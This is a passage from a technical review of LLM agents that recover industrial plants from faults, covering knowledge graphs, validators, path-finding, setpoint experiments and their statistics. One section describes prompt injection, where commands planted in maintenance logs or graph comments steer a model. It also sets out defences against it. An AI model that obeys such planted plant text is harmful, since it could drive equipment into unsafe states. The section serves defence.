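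The chosen state already determines the actuators, so the LLM has little to decide at this point. Vyas and colleagues found that neither of their two models omitted a required actuator. They credit the graph for this but report no comparison without it. GPT-4o-mini's actuator errors were all additions, such as switching on a degraded main pump that was not on the list. The researchers recommend limiting the Action Agent to the chosen route's actuators. Fixed code could also copy the list directly, which would leave the LLM only the choice of route.

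### How reliably models read a plant graph

Alimin and Schweidtmann compared several ways of giving a P&ID to an LLM. They used one sample diagram and 19 questions, such as which valves to close to isolate a tank from all upstream equipment. Another LLM scored the answers from 0 to 1.

GPT-5's average score was 0.94 with a simplified graph, 0.89 with the original machine-readable drawing file and 0.76 with an image. For questions that required tracing a path, the scores were 0.92, 0.87 and 0.67. Each score averages correctness with relevance, completeness and coherence, so it is not the proportion of correct answers. One model gave the wrong set pressure for a safety valve and still scored 0.6 for relevance.

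The graph's level of detail also affected GPT-5's scores. A complete graph raised its score for looking up single facts from 0.91 to 0.95 but lowered its score for tracing paths from 0.92 to 0.82. A recovery agent needs both kinds of answer, so designers may want different versions of the graph for different queries.

Giving the model a filtered version of the whole graph worked best, with an average of 0.84 across the commercial models. Methods that retrieved only part of the graph scored lower: 0.72 when the software traced paths step by step, 0.71 for a similarity search and 0.67 when the LLM wrote its own database queries. Supplying the whole graph is possible for a small diagram, but in a large plant the software has to select part of it, and the methods that did this were less accurate. CPSMod's predefined templates might avoid some of this loss, but the benchmark did not include them.

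### Extracting the graph from drawings

In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues describe building the knowledge graph as the largest cost of deployment. Most industrial P&IDs still exist only as PDFs or on paper, so engineers have to convert them before software can search them. Multimodal LLMs, which accept images as well as text, could do part of this conversion.

In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how well Gemini 3.0 Pro converts such drawings into graphs. They used two diagrams, one with 38 tagged items and 53 connections and the other with 73 items and 101 connections. They tested two methods, running each ten times. In the one-step method, the model produced the whole graph from the drawing. In the two-step method, the model first listed the tags, and a separate instance then inferred the connections.

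| Method | Tags correct, smaller diagram | Connections correct, smaller diagram | Tags correct, larger diagram | Connections correct, larger diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 86.3% | 55.6% | 78.4% | 58.9% |
| One step, with process overview | 87.4% | 60.0% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Two steps | 100% | 50.2% | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two steps, with overview and design rules | 100% | 80.6% | 99.7% | 74.1% |

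Even the best method got about a quarter of the connections in the larger diagram wrong. Correcting its graph would have taken 48 changes on average, including removing items and connections that were not in the drawing. The smaller diagram's graph would have needed 24.

In the best method, the instance that infers the connections is not given the drawing. It receives the list of tags, a summary of the process and a document on how engineers usually connect equipment, so it reconstructs a typical plant with those tags. It is most likely to get unusual connections wrong, and a recovery may depend on one of them, such as a bypass added years after construction.

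Both diagrams followed one drawing standard and used consistent tags, so older drawings will probably be harder. *Case Study* (2025), on digitising gas-plant documents, notes that handwritten annotations and differences in style can reduce recognition accuracy. According to *Advanced Integration of Discrete Line Segments in Digitized P&ID* (2025), a break in a continuous line can also give one connection several identification numbers, and software may then treat that connection as several pipes.

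### Checking the graph

Some errors in the graph are more dangerous than others. If the link between P102 and tank B201 is missing, the agent will not find the bypass, and the plant will probably end up in its fallback state. The plant then loses production, but this need not be dangerous. A wrong tag can send a sensible command to the wrong pump, and a limit that is too high can make a dangerous setpoint look acceptable. If an interlock is missing from the graph, the agent may propose a forbidden action, although the real interlock should still block it.

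Some errors can be found by checking the graph alone. SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) lets engineers write rules that every entry must satisfy, for example that each pump has an inlet and an outlet. A program then lists all violations. Writing the rules takes expertise, so Westermann, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025), in *Automated Validation of Textual Constraints Against AutomationML via LLMs and SHACL*, asked GPT-4.1 to draft them from written guidelines. They tested three rules about connections between devices and a communication network. The drafts were mostly right, but experts had to correct them. In two of the three rules, the model had not allowed for links in both directions, which the guidelines did not mention. The corrected rules caught the errors planted in a sample model.

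Software can also repair the errors it finds. *Rule-based autocorrection of Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs) on graphs* (2025) describes fixed rules for finding and replacing abnormal patterns. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026), which is about machine-learning models and not plants, uses an LLM for the repairs. The LLM receives the list of violations and the original sources, fills in what is missing and repeats the process until no violations remain. This could be risky in a plant graph. If a rule requires every pump to have an outlet, the LLM could satisfy it by inventing one, replacing a visible gap with a plausible falsehood.

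Checking also has to continue as the graph grows. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that saves time by checking only newly added items. Its developers acknowledge that this leaves a gap, which they partly close with a later check of the full graph. A change to one pipe can make an older entry wrong, so a plant would need the full check after each modification.

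No rule of this kind can establish that the graph matches the plant. If an extraction program swaps the tags of two identical valves, the result still satisfies every constraint. Finding such an error requires a comparison with something outside the graph:

- **Control-system configuration.** It lists the instruments and actuators that the control system actually uses and which controller drives which valve. An automatic comparison can find missing or misspelt tags. It reveals little about manual valves or the route of a pipe.
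- **Field walkdown.** Engineers follow the pipes through the plant with the drawing in hand and mark every difference. This can find an undocumented bypass or a line that someone has removed. It takes a lot of time, and insulation or buried pipework may hide parts of the route.
- **Engineer review.** Someone who knows the process can recognise a connection that makes no sense, or an interlock that should exist but does not. The reviewer still has to examine every connection, because nothing marks the wrong ones.

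Comparing plant documents with each other can show where to check for errors first. Parham, of the company uc2c.ai, describes a system in which LLMs link evidence from P&IDs, equipment registers, hazard analyses, change records and incident reports. If a change record mentions a new valve that is absent from the P&ID, the drawing is probably out of date. The vendor is reporting its own case study, which is better evidence that the approach is possible than that it finds most discrepancies.

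Vyas and colleagues say that automated extraction from safety-critical documents still needs human review, and they want people to review the mappings and interlocks before an agent moves to a more realistic environment. They do not say how many errors reviewers should expect to find. Their experiments do not help estimate this number, because the researchers built both the graph and the simulated plant and did not test the agents with a graph that contained deliberate errors.

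### When the agent and the validator share an error

An error in the knowledge graph can get past the check that should catch it, because the check relies on the same graph. In the equations of Vyas and colleagues, the graph K is an input to both the retrieval function R(K, xₜ, fₜ), which supplies the prompt, and the validator V(xₜ, âₜ, K, M). Safety engineers call such an error a common cause, because one defect disables two protections that were meant to back each other up.

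Suppose maintenance staff have disconnected the bypass from tank B201, but the graph still contains it. P101 fails, and the LLM proposes the bypass. The validator checks that P102 exists, that the state is reachable and that the actuators match the state. The proposal passes because all of this is true in the graph, so nothing triggers a reprompt. A digital twin would catch the error only if it reflected the real piping. If engineers built the twin from the same outdated P&ID, the simulated tank would empty as planned.

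A hypothetical example shows how much a validator's independence matters. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 recovery routes in a graph do not exist in the plant. A validator that has its own source of knowledge and catches 95% of these would let one through. A validator that relies entirely on the same graph would let all 20 through. Testing the second validator on other kinds of error, such as invented equipment names, would not reveal this weakness.

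A validator written as fixed code still has this problem, because correct code gives a wrong answer from wrong data. In Schall's design, which bases its validation on the P&ID, the validator could accept a route that no longer exists if the drawing is outdated.

Designers can give the agent, the validator and the digital twin separate sources of plant knowledge. The agent could read the graph, while the validator takes its limits and interlocks from the approved control-system configuration. Engineers could adjust the digital twin to recorded plant data, which would expose a pipe that never carries flow. If the sources disagreed, the system could withhold the action and ask a person. Separate databases take more work to maintain, and they help only if nobody generates one from another.

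### Manipulated plant text

An LLM receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. If someone writes a command into a maintenance log, a model that reads the log may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Vyas and colleagues consider it a credible threat once an LLM reads text from the plant.

Such text could reach the LLM through the knowledge graph, because CPSMod entries carry labels and comments in ordinary language to help the LLM interpret them, and these can end up in the prompt. It could also come from alarm descriptions, shift notes and scanned drawings if the agent reads them. Text can also mislead without an attacker. For example, an instruction for staff to keep using the bypass until a repair is complete may stay in the log for years after the repair.

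A plant can limit who may edit these texts, record who changed them and when, and add only reviewed entries to the graph. Vyas and colleagues call for an explicit boundary between office IT and operational technology, the computers and networks that run the plant. They also want the system to log each proposal with the context it retrieved, which would let investigators find the sentence that influenced a decision.

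Restricting the LLM to a list of permitted states or setpoints also helps, because injected text can then at most steer it towards a bad choice from that list. A validator made of fixed code does not interpret sentences, so injected text has no effect on it, whereas a validator built on an LLM could be misled by the same text as the agent. However, fixed code does not protect against a changed number. An attacker who raises a temperature limit in a shared graph alters both the agent's proposal and the test it has to pass.

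## Recovery by changing operating mode

Some faults leave a plant able to run safely in a different operating mode, for example with a bypass pump doing the work of the main one. Recovery then means finding a permitted sequence of modes that leads from the faulty condition to an acceptable one. In the finite state machine that Vyas and colleagues use to represent these modes, a fault closes the transitions whose guards no longer hold. If T is the set of all transitions and T_f is the subset that stays open under fault f, the agent has to find a path

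s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ, with every step in T_f

Here s₀ is the state in which the fault occurred and sₙ is an acceptable operating state. The agent must also name the actuators that each state on the path requires.

### A route through the mixing module

In normal operation, the four-tank mixing module passes through eight states: an initial one, three for filling tanks B201 to B203, and four for emptying B201 to B204. Suppose the main line clogs just after the third tank has filled. Three tanks still have to be emptied, and in each case the module can use either the main pump P101 or the bypass pump P102. Without a fault there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible routes. The clog closes every transition to a state that uses P101, which leaves one:

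| State | Outlet valve open | Pump on |
|---|---|---|
| Empty B201 through the bypass | B201 | P102 |
| Empty B202 through the bypass | B202 | P102 |
| Empty B203 through the bypass | B203 | P102 |

As this simplified table shows, the agent can go wrong by choosing a closed route, or by choosing the right state and then switching on the wrong equipment, such as P101 alongside P102.

In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues specify that a failed pump, a degraded pump, a clogged main line or a leak closes the main route. A sensor fault leaves it open, so switching to the bypass would be unnecessary. These rules are design decisions, and in the earlier plant-description experiment by Gill and colleagues, the correct response to a clogged pipe was instead to give P101 more power. A recovery therefore counts as correct in these tests if it follows the researchers' rules, but it may not be the best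 action on a real plant.

### Finding paths in random state machines

In 2025, Vyas and Mercangöz tested path-finding on its own, using random state machines that did not correspond to any physical plant. They generated 20 machines for each of ten sizes, ranging from 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 transitions. The abstract gives the total as 180, but ten table rows of 20 make 200. In each machine, one state represented a fault and another normal operation.

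The LLM received each state machine as a list of permitted next states. In the notation {0: [1, 2], 1: [2], 2: [0]}, state 0 leads to state 1 or 2, state 1 leads to 2, and state 2 leads back to 0. The LLM proposed a path, and a second component checked each step for forbidden transitions. If it found one, the LLM received a new prompt, up to five times.

| Model | Valid at first, all sizes | Valid in the end, all sizes | Valid at first, 25 states | Valid in the end, 25 states |
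|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 53% | 61% | 25% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The figures for all sizes are averages over the ten rows. Both OpenAI models eventually found a valid path every time, though not always the shortest. For any size, the average path was at most half a step too long with GPT-4o, about one step with GPT-4o-mini and about three with Llama. In a plant, an extra step could mean passing through a mode unnecessarily.

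The large state machines were easier than their size suggests. They had 25 states and 300 of the 600 possible transitions. When half of all transitions exist, two randomly chosen states are almost always within two steps of each other, so the LLM rarely had to plan far ahead. An operating sequence can be much longer and offer fewer shortcuts. The mixing module, for example, takes seven steps to get from its first state to its last.

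The method for generating the state machines also did not guarantee a path from the start to the goal. It only ensured that every state had at least one link, in or out. Possibly for this reason, the GPT-4o-mini results for the smallest machines are inconsistent. The share of valid paths is 75% at first and 100% in the end, with an average of zero reprompts, which cannot all be true of the same 20 machines.

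### The mixing-module experiment of 2026

In their main study, Vyas and colleagues tested the choice of both states and actuators on a simulation of the mixing module. They ran each of five faults ten times with each model. A run succeeded if the module reached a stable final condition without violating a safety limit or exceeding the permitted number of reprompts.

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini: runs rescued by reprompting |
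|---|---|---|---|
| Pump failure | 10/10 | 10/10 | 100% |
| Pump degradation | 10/10 | 5/10 | 44% |
| Clogging | 10/10 | 10/10 | 100% |
| Sensor fault | 10/10 | 6/10 | 33% |
| Leak | 10/10 | 10/10 | 100% |
| Total as published | 60/60 | 51/60 | 80% |

The last column covers only runs that needed at least one correction. GPT-4.1-mini needed none.

The published totals do not match the rows above them. The five faults add up to 50 runs per model, with 50 successes for GPT-4.1-mini and 41 for GPT-4o-mini. Vyas and colleagues also ran ten fault-free trials per model, which would explain the totals, but they describe the evaluation as covering only faults. Without these trials, GPT-4o-mini's success rate is 82% instead of 85%. Ten runs per fault is also a small sample, since a model that fails one time in ten would still complete all ten runs about a third of the time.

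Under pump degradation, GPT-4o-mini made its mistakes when choosing actuators. It listed everything the bypass state required, then also switched on the degraded main pump. Of the 184 activations it proposed, 71 were surplus. Vyas and colleagues measure this with precision, the share of proposed activations that were correct, and recall, the share of required activations that the model proposed:

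precision = 113 / 184 = 61.4%

recall = 113 / 113 = 100%

Only 52% of the proposals contained exactly the right set of actuators. The Planning Agent had already dealt with the fault by choosing the bypass, but the Action Agent reconsidered it. Vyas and colleagues suggest that weaker models add "common-sense" reasoning that conflicts with the formal description of the process. For example, a model could propose running both pumps because the degraded one still moves some liquid. In a real plant, this could waste power, damage a pump or cause an unintended flow.

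With a sensor fault, the mistakes came earlier, in planning. Only 64.6% of GPT-4o-mini's plans were correct, because it often chose the bypass when the main route was still available. The Action Agent then carried out these plans without error. Using the bypass needlessly is probably less dangerous than running a degraded pump, since the liquid can still reach B204. But it gives up a working route, and if P102 then failed, an agent that had wrongly ruled out P101 might stop the process unnecessarily.

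Neither model omitted a required actuator in any of its required activations (780 for GPT-4.1-mini and 895 for GPT-4o-mini). GPT-4o-mini had missed some in each of Gill and colleagues' earlier tests. The knowledge graph may not explain all of this improvement, because the later experiment also split the work between two agents and changed the correct response to a clog.

### Why reprompting fixed some errors and not others

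Based on the rescue rates, GPT-4o-mini must have needed a correction in nine of the ten runs with pump degradation, and four of those runs recovered. With the sensor fault, six runs needed a correction and two recovered. For the other three faults, every run that needed a correction recovered.

Vyas and colleagues distinguish occasional mistakes from systematic ones. If the model has overlooked a guard, pointing this out may be enough to correct it. But if its proposals rest on the assumption that a degraded pump should help, it may keep making the same proposal in different forms. That assumption is less plausible for a failed pump, which may be why the model corrected itself more reliably in that case.

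The 2025 test shows how little repeated attempts can achieve. On the largest state machines, Llama's first path was valid 25% of the time. Six independent attempts with the same chance of success would have produced a valid path in

1 − 0.75⁶ = 82%

of cases. The actual figure was 30%. Vyas and Mercangöz report that most reprompts led to a path the model had already tried, although the new prompt told it to avoid earlier paths. They set the temperature to zero, so the model strongly favoured its most probable answer. A reprompt could change that answer only if the added feedback made another one more probable.

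The lack of reliable fault location, which Vyas and colleagues blame for the failures in the 2026 study, does not explain the surplus pump activations very well. The monitoring layer had supplied the correct fault and the Planning Agent had chosen the correct state, so the Action Agent had the information it needed but overrode it. A symbolic validator that removed every actuator not on the list would have prevented this, but a better diagnosis would not have.

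### The case for ordinary graph search

The main objection to using an LLM here is that ordinary graph search solves the path problem exactly. Breadth-first search starts from the current state and marks every state one open transition away, then every state two away, and so on. It stops when it reaches the goal, which gives a shortest path, or when it runs out of new states, which proves that no path exists. For the largest machines in the 2025 test, it would examine at most 25 states and 300 transitions, which takes a tiny fraction of a second.

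Graph search can also take risk into account. If engineers assign a risk score to each transition, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the lowest total. Vyas and Mercangöz listed both algorithms in their prompt as skills the LLM should have, but they could have run either one directly. On the same task, a graph search program would have found a shortest path at the first attempt whenever one existed, whereas GPT-4o's first proposal was an invalid path in 7% of cases.

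The mixing module hardly requires a search. According to the tutorial, four of the five faults require the bypass and the fifth requires the main pump, so a five-entry table would be enough. Vyas and colleagues themselves advise against using the framework when the problem amounts to a lookup.

Vyas and colleagues reply that the LLM also interprets faults, explains its proposals and weighs setpoints, and that engineers can extend the system by adding to the knowledge graph. A search program can read the same graph, and could also use a second bypass once engineers had added it with its transitions and guards, so easy extension does not favour the LLM. Interpretation is a better reason to use one. Suppose a maintenance note says that P101 vibrates badly above half speed, and nobody has written a guard for this. A search program will treat the main route as either fully open or fully closed,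 but an LLM might infer that the route is usable at low speed, or that the module should use the bypass until someone has inspected the pump.

Neither experiment tested this ability properly. The random state machines came with no fault descriptions. On the mixing module, the guards the LLM received already specified how the route depended on the fault. The tests therefore support the claim that an LLM can follow an explicit state machine, which GPT-4.1-mini did without error, but they provide little evidence that it can work out the effect of a fault the state machine does not cover. To test that, researchers could leave a fault's guards out of the graph, describe the fault only in a note, and check which transitions the LLM treats as closed. They would also have to ask operators whether the explanations helped, which neither study did.

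Classical methods can also do without a list of faults. *Reconfiguring Hybrid Systems Using SAT* (Balzereit and Niggemann, 2021) describes software that uses only measurements to recover simulated tank systems from faults. It classifies each level or temperature as too low, acceptable or too high. Logical rules connect each deviation to possible remedies. If the level in tank 1 is too low, for example, the software must close a certain valve or replace the tank with a spare. A SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for valve and pump settings that satisfy all the rules with as few changes as possible.

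The software recovered all 62 single faults and 87 of the 97 cases overall. It solved only 17 of the 27 combinations of faults that included a sudden change, such as an abrupt drop in a tank's level, and in these the rules often contradicted each other. The method also assumes that every relevant variable is measured and that each valve or pump is either on or off, and someone has to write the rules. Still, it shows that a recovery system does not need a separate branch for every fault, which weakens one of the main arguments for using an LLM. The two approaches have not been tested on the same faults, so it is unclear which would handle unusual ones better.

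Combining an LLM with a search program may be more promising than choosing between them. The LLM could read the maintenance note and propose which transitions to close, and the search program could then find the path. An engineer could check the proposed closures separately from the path. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compares nine LLMs with the classical planner Fast Downward, finds that even the best LLMs did not plan robustly, and recommends a similar combination for robots.

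LLMs have since become much better at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several LLMs 360 new tasks based on an international planning competition and checked the solutions with separate software. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the strongest classical planner solved 234. Gemini's performance fell when the researchers replaced the names in the tasks with meaningless ones, but it remained competitive. These tasks are much harder than finding a short path among 25 states.

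The models in the recovery experiments were small and, by late 2026, old. Even the newer of the two in the mixing-module study, GPT-4.1-mini, dates from 2025. The errors in these experiments are therefore poor evidence of what the best current models would do. The follow-up, *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), uses some newer models, including GPT-5 nano and Qwen3 8B, but these are small too. A plant that has to run its model on site may have to accept a small one, so surplus actions could remain a practical problem. Larger models would probably choose fewer wrong routes, but they could at best match graph search when the state machine is complete.

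## Recovery by changing setpoints

Some faults don't require a different operating mode. For example, a stirred-tank reactor with a fouled cooling jacket can stay in normal operation if its control loops are given setpoints they can still reach. The agent then has to choose setpoint values instead of a route through a state machine. Software can easily check that a value is within its permitted range, but this doesn't establish that the damaged plant can reach it.

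### Setpoints that are permitted but unreachable

To hold the reactor at a steady temperature, the jacket must remove heat as fast as the reaction releases it:

Q_reaction = Q_cooling, with Q_cooling ≤ Q_max

Q_max is the most heat the jacket can remove at that temperature, with the cooling valve fully open. If the reaction releases more than this, no valve position can balance the equation and the temperature rises.

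Take an illustrative example with invented numbers. The reaction releases 100 kW and the clean jacket can remove up to 125 kW. Fouling then takes away 30% of the cooling capacity:

125 kW × (1 − 0.30) = 87.5 kW

The jacket is now 12.5 kW short of the cooling needed. If the feed stayed the same, the temperature in a vessel holding 1,000 kg of liquid with a heat capacity of 4 kJ per kg per kelvin would at first rise by about 11 K per hour. If the heat release is proportional to the feed, cutting the feed to 87.5% of its normal value would stop the rise, and cutting it to 80% would leave 7.5 kW of spare cooling, enough to lower the temperature by about 7 K per hour.

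Lowering the temperature setpoint may be permitted, but it cannot make a fully open valve provide more cooling. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues call such a setpoint numerically valid but infeasible.

The right feed cut also depends on the other setpoints. If the level stays constant, a smaller feed spends longer in the reactor and a larger share of it reacts, so the heat release falls proportionally less than the feed. For a simple first-order reaction that normally converts 80% of the reactant, the feed in the example would have to fall to about 85%. Lowering the level would shorten the liquid's time in the reactor again, but less of the jacket wall would then touch the liquid.

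A permitted setpoint can also make a fault worse. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz simulate a reactor and a distillation column that produce acetone. The column's vapour condenses and collects in a drum, from which pumps return part of the liquid to the column as reflux and withdraw the rest as product. The agent may set the drum's contents anywhere between 16 and 40 kmol, which is above the level of about 10.6 kmol at which the safety system stops the plant.

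In one test the drum leaked, and an agent based on GPT-5 nano lowered its level setpoint without any check of the consequences. The level loop then withdrew more product, which emptied the drum faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened. In another run, the system simulated each proposal before applying it. It cut the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column, which reduced the demand for reflux. The drum then held enough liquid until the simulated leak ended.

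Changing a setpoint does not always keep the plant within its safety limits. In four of the 20 fault scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling. The condenser's valve is normally about 60% open, and the fault reduces the valve's effectiveness to 20%, so opening it fully would provide only about a third of the normal cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz tested a catalogue of single actions, including feed cuts and temperature changes, and none kept the plant within those limits, though a combination might have worked. If no combination works, the right response is a controlled shutdown, and an agent that keeps looking for a better setpoint delays it.

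### The reactor experiment

In their main study, Vyas and colleagues tested setpoint recovery on the simulated reactor with its three PID loops. They injected three faults: a fouled jacket, a degraded outlet pump and a cooling valve stuck nearly closed. For each fault, the LLM proposed new setpoints for temperature, level and inlet flow.

The LLM had up to five reprompts to find values that passed the simulation. The researchers ran each fault ten times with each model.

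| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fouled jacket | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Degraded pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10/10 | 4/10 |
| Total | 28/30 (93.3%) | 23/30 (76.7%) |

The degraded pump was the easiest fault, and neither model needed a second attempt. With the stuck valve, GPT-4.1-mini found acceptable values in all 10 runs, after about two reprompts on average. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four runs, each time on its first proposal, and reprompting did not help in the other six. If the two models were equally capable, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The difference between 8 and 9 successes under fouling is not meaningful with so few runs.

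GPT-4o-mini handled fouling much better than the stuck valve, which is odd because both faults limit cooling and call for less feed. The size of the required cut may explain the difference. Fouling develops gradually, while a stuck valve can remove much of the cooling at once. If only 50 kW of cooling remained in the illustrative reactor, the feed would have to fall by half. If a model lowered the feed by five percentage points at each attempt, the feed would still be at 70% after the first proposal and five reprompts.

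Vyas and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the system applied a validated proposal from the LLM within the reprompt limit. If the fallback took over, they counted the run as a failure, even if the reactor kept running. This is sensible, because otherwise the LLM would get credit for recoveries achieved by fixed code. But under this rule, GPT-4o-mini's six failures with the stuck valve were not necessarily unsafe.

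A run can also count as a success even if the reactor temporarily leaves its normal limits. In the plotted fouling run, the temperature passed the normal safety threshold before the feed cut brought it back. Earlier intervention should be possible. In the illustrative reactor, the jacket could lose a fifth of its capacity before the cooling fell short, so an agent that responded as the cooling valve gradually opened could lower the feed before the temperature rose.

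The paper's discussion overstates the results by reporting "100% success across all scenarios" for GPT-4.1-mini. That is true of the mixing module, but the model failed in two of the ten fouling runs on the reactor. Another passage in the discussion does mention fouling as an exception. With only ten runs, the true success rate under fouling could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

The published rescue rates (the share of reprompted runs that eventually succeeded) are also unreliable. The rate for GPT-4.1-mini under fouling is 43%, which would require at least four failed runs, but only two runs failed. The overall rate for GPT-4o-mini is 50%, but the figures for the individual faults imply one rescue in about eight runs.

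The experiment also doesn't compare the LLM with a simpler method. The heat balance already determines roughly how far to cut the feed, and model predictive control could calculate all three setpoints together. The researchers' own fallback policy was a suitable baseline. Running it from the start on all three faults would have shown whether the LLM added anything.

### Letting the model set the heater power

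When an LLM changes a setpoint, the PID loops still handle the second-by-second control. In 2025, Vyas and Mercangöz tested an LLM that controlled the equipment directly. They used two small laboratory heaters, each on its own Temperature Control Lab (TCLab) board, and a fan constantly cooled one of them to imitate a fault. The LLM had to hold the average temperature of the two heaters at a target. Every 30 seconds, it chose a power between 0 and 0.3 watts for each heater. Other agents checked whether these powers were within their limits and would bring the average closer to the target.

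The delays on the real hardware were too long for this scheme. Each command was meant to cover only 30 seconds, but an answer took 34.18 seconds on average and 72.69 seconds at worst, and the heaters kept running on the previous command until it arrived. By the time the LLM was reprompted, the readings no longer matched the situation it had been reasoning about, which led to further reprompts and longer delays.

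Results on the hardware were also hard to repeat, so the researchers built a digital twin of the heaters and paused it while the LLM worked. The delay on the twin averaged 12.49 seconds, though one answer took 93 seconds.

The table compares the LLMs with a PID controller. The mean absolute error is the average distance from the target temperature, weighted by time. The root mean square error gives more weight to large deviations.

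| Controller | System | Mean absolute error (K) | Root mean square error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Hardware | 0.76 | 1.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | Hardware | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| PID | Digital twin | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | Digital twin | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o | Digital twin | 0.82 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Digital twin | 1.29 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.2 | Digital twin | 1.88 | 2.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | Digital twin | 2.12 | 2.45 |

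On the twin, the best LLM's error was about three times PID's by either measure, and the worst LLM's mean absolute error was about ten times PID's, so the paper's abstract is wrong to call the LLM's performance "similar" to PID. The description is arguable for the hardware, where GPT-3.5's mean absolute error was 35% higher than PID's and its root mean square error 11% higher. The twin is the fairer test of control quality because its conditions were repeatable and it was paused so that the LLM's delays didn't affect the results. An average error of 0.6 K hardly matters for a small heater, but there is no reason to accept it when a standard PID controller does better. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that PID remains the best choice for loops where delay matters.

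### Errors in physical reasoning

Some of the LLMs' mistakes on the heaters came from poor physics. The prompt gave the data needed for a heater's energy balance:

m·c_p·dT/dt = Q − U·A·(T − Tₐ) − ε·σ·A·(T⁴ − Tₐ⁴)

On the left is the heat the heater stores as its temperature T rises, where m is its mass and c_p its specific heat capacity. On the right are the supplied power Q, the loss to the surrounding air at temperature Tₐ, and the loss by radiation. Vyas and Mercangöz describe three kinds of error in the LLMs' calculations:

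- **Ignoring the starting temperatures.** The LLM gave both heaters 0.25 watts although one was already hotter, which overheated it further.
- **Leaving out heat losses.** It treated all the supplied energy as if it stayed in the heater.
- **Solving the equation in one step.** It jumped straight to the temperature after 30 seconds instead of calculating the change in small steps.

An LLM that ignores heat losses will greatly overestimate how much the heater warms. With the values in the prompt, a heater at 305.6 K in a room at 293.15 K loses about 0.23 watts. If this LLM supplies 0.291 watts for 30 seconds, it will predict a rise of 4.4 K. The actual rise is about 0.9 K, because only about 0.06 watts is left to warm the heater.

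In one comparison, the LLM predicted a temperature of 309.52 K after 30 seconds, 3.31 K above the simulated value of 306.21 K. The error after three seconds had been only 0.09 K. The predicted temperature rose by about 0.41 K every three seconds, as it would if the heater lost no heat. The error came mainly from the predicted slope rather than the single large step, since extending the simulation's initial slope to 30 seconds would have missed the correct value by only about 0.1 K.

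In another calculation, the LLM made more basic mistakes. It subtracted losses in watts from heat in joules without multiplying the losses by time. It also predicted that a heater already colder than the room would cool by almost another 5 K, when the room would have warmed it.

These models are old, and newer ones make fewer such errors. A simulator can also do the arithmetic, as it does in the reactor study, so the LLM does not have to predict exact temperatures. The LLM still has to choose which variable to change and in which direction, and it can choose wrongly even with plenty of information. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini extra material, such as an operating manual and descriptions of the process dynamics, for six scenarios in which the agent had failed. This did not consistently help. In several trials, both models kept proposing more reflux while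 the drum that supplies it was running empty.

Those are small models too. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports much better results with newer reasoning models that make checked setpoint changes on a simulated chemical plant. However, a fixed rule table kept the plant within its limits equally well.

### Changing the mode and then the setpoints

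Many recoveries need both a new operating mode and new setpoints. For example, if one of a plant's two parallel feed pumps fails, the plant may have to switch to a single-pump mode, and its old flow setpoint may be too high for the remaining pump. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend that the system first check that the state machine permits the mode change, then test setpoints for the new mode in simulation.

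A rejection at one stage may result from a mistake at the other. In the pump example, the LLM might choose the correct single-pump mode but keep the old flow setpoint. The simulation then shows the flow falling short, and the system reports that the recovery has failed. If this message goes to the Planning Agent, the agent may abandon the correct mode and perhaps propose a shutdown. It would be better to keep the mode and lower the flow setpoint.

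An Action Agent may also keep changing setpoints when none can work. If the remaining pump can't supply even the lowest flow at which the new mode is stable, every setpoint will fail, but an agent that receives only the simulation results may use up all its reprompts on slightly different values. Flows and temperatures may also briefly leave their normal ranges while the plant is switching modes, so a test that ends too early could lead the agent to reject setpoints because of a disturbance that would soon have passed.

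Vyas and colleagues therefore want the software to track which stage the recovery has reached. It could label each rejection with the mode, the setpoints and the check that failed, and keep a separate history for each stage. It could also return to the Planning Agent only when there is evidence that no setpoint will work in the chosen mode, for example because the simulation fails even at the lowest permitted flow. Running out of reprompts is weaker evidence, since GPT-4o-mini ran out on the stuck valve even though acceptable setpoints existed.

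Another option is to test the whole recovery at once. In *OperAItor*, the LLM can submit up to three commands together, such as starting a standby pump and changing a setpoint, and the simulation predicts their combined effect. This avoids rejecting a mode change merely because its setpoints have not arrived yet. However, if the combined plan fails, the system may need further simulations to find which command caused the failure.

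The mixing-module and reactor experiments do not test how well an LLM handles these problems, because each experiment involves only one of the two stages. An LLM could succeed often at each task separately and still fail often at a recovery that combines them.

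## Checking a proposed action before execution

Any proposal the validator accepts takes effect automatically. Vyas and colleagues call the validator the most consequential design decision in their framework. They distinguish symbolic validation, which compares a proposal with stored facts and rules about the plant, from simulation-based validation, which predicts how the plant would respond over time. Symbolic checks are fast and always give the same verdict on the same input. It makes sense to run them first, so that a proposal naming a non-existent valve never reaches the simulator.

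### One bad proposal and seven checks

In the illustrative reactor from the previous section, the reaction releases 100 kW at the normal feed rate, and the fouled jacket can remove at most 87.5 kW. Suppose the LLM proposes cutting the feed to 95% of normal. This is the right kind of action, but the cut is too small. The proposal arrives in a fixed format:

```
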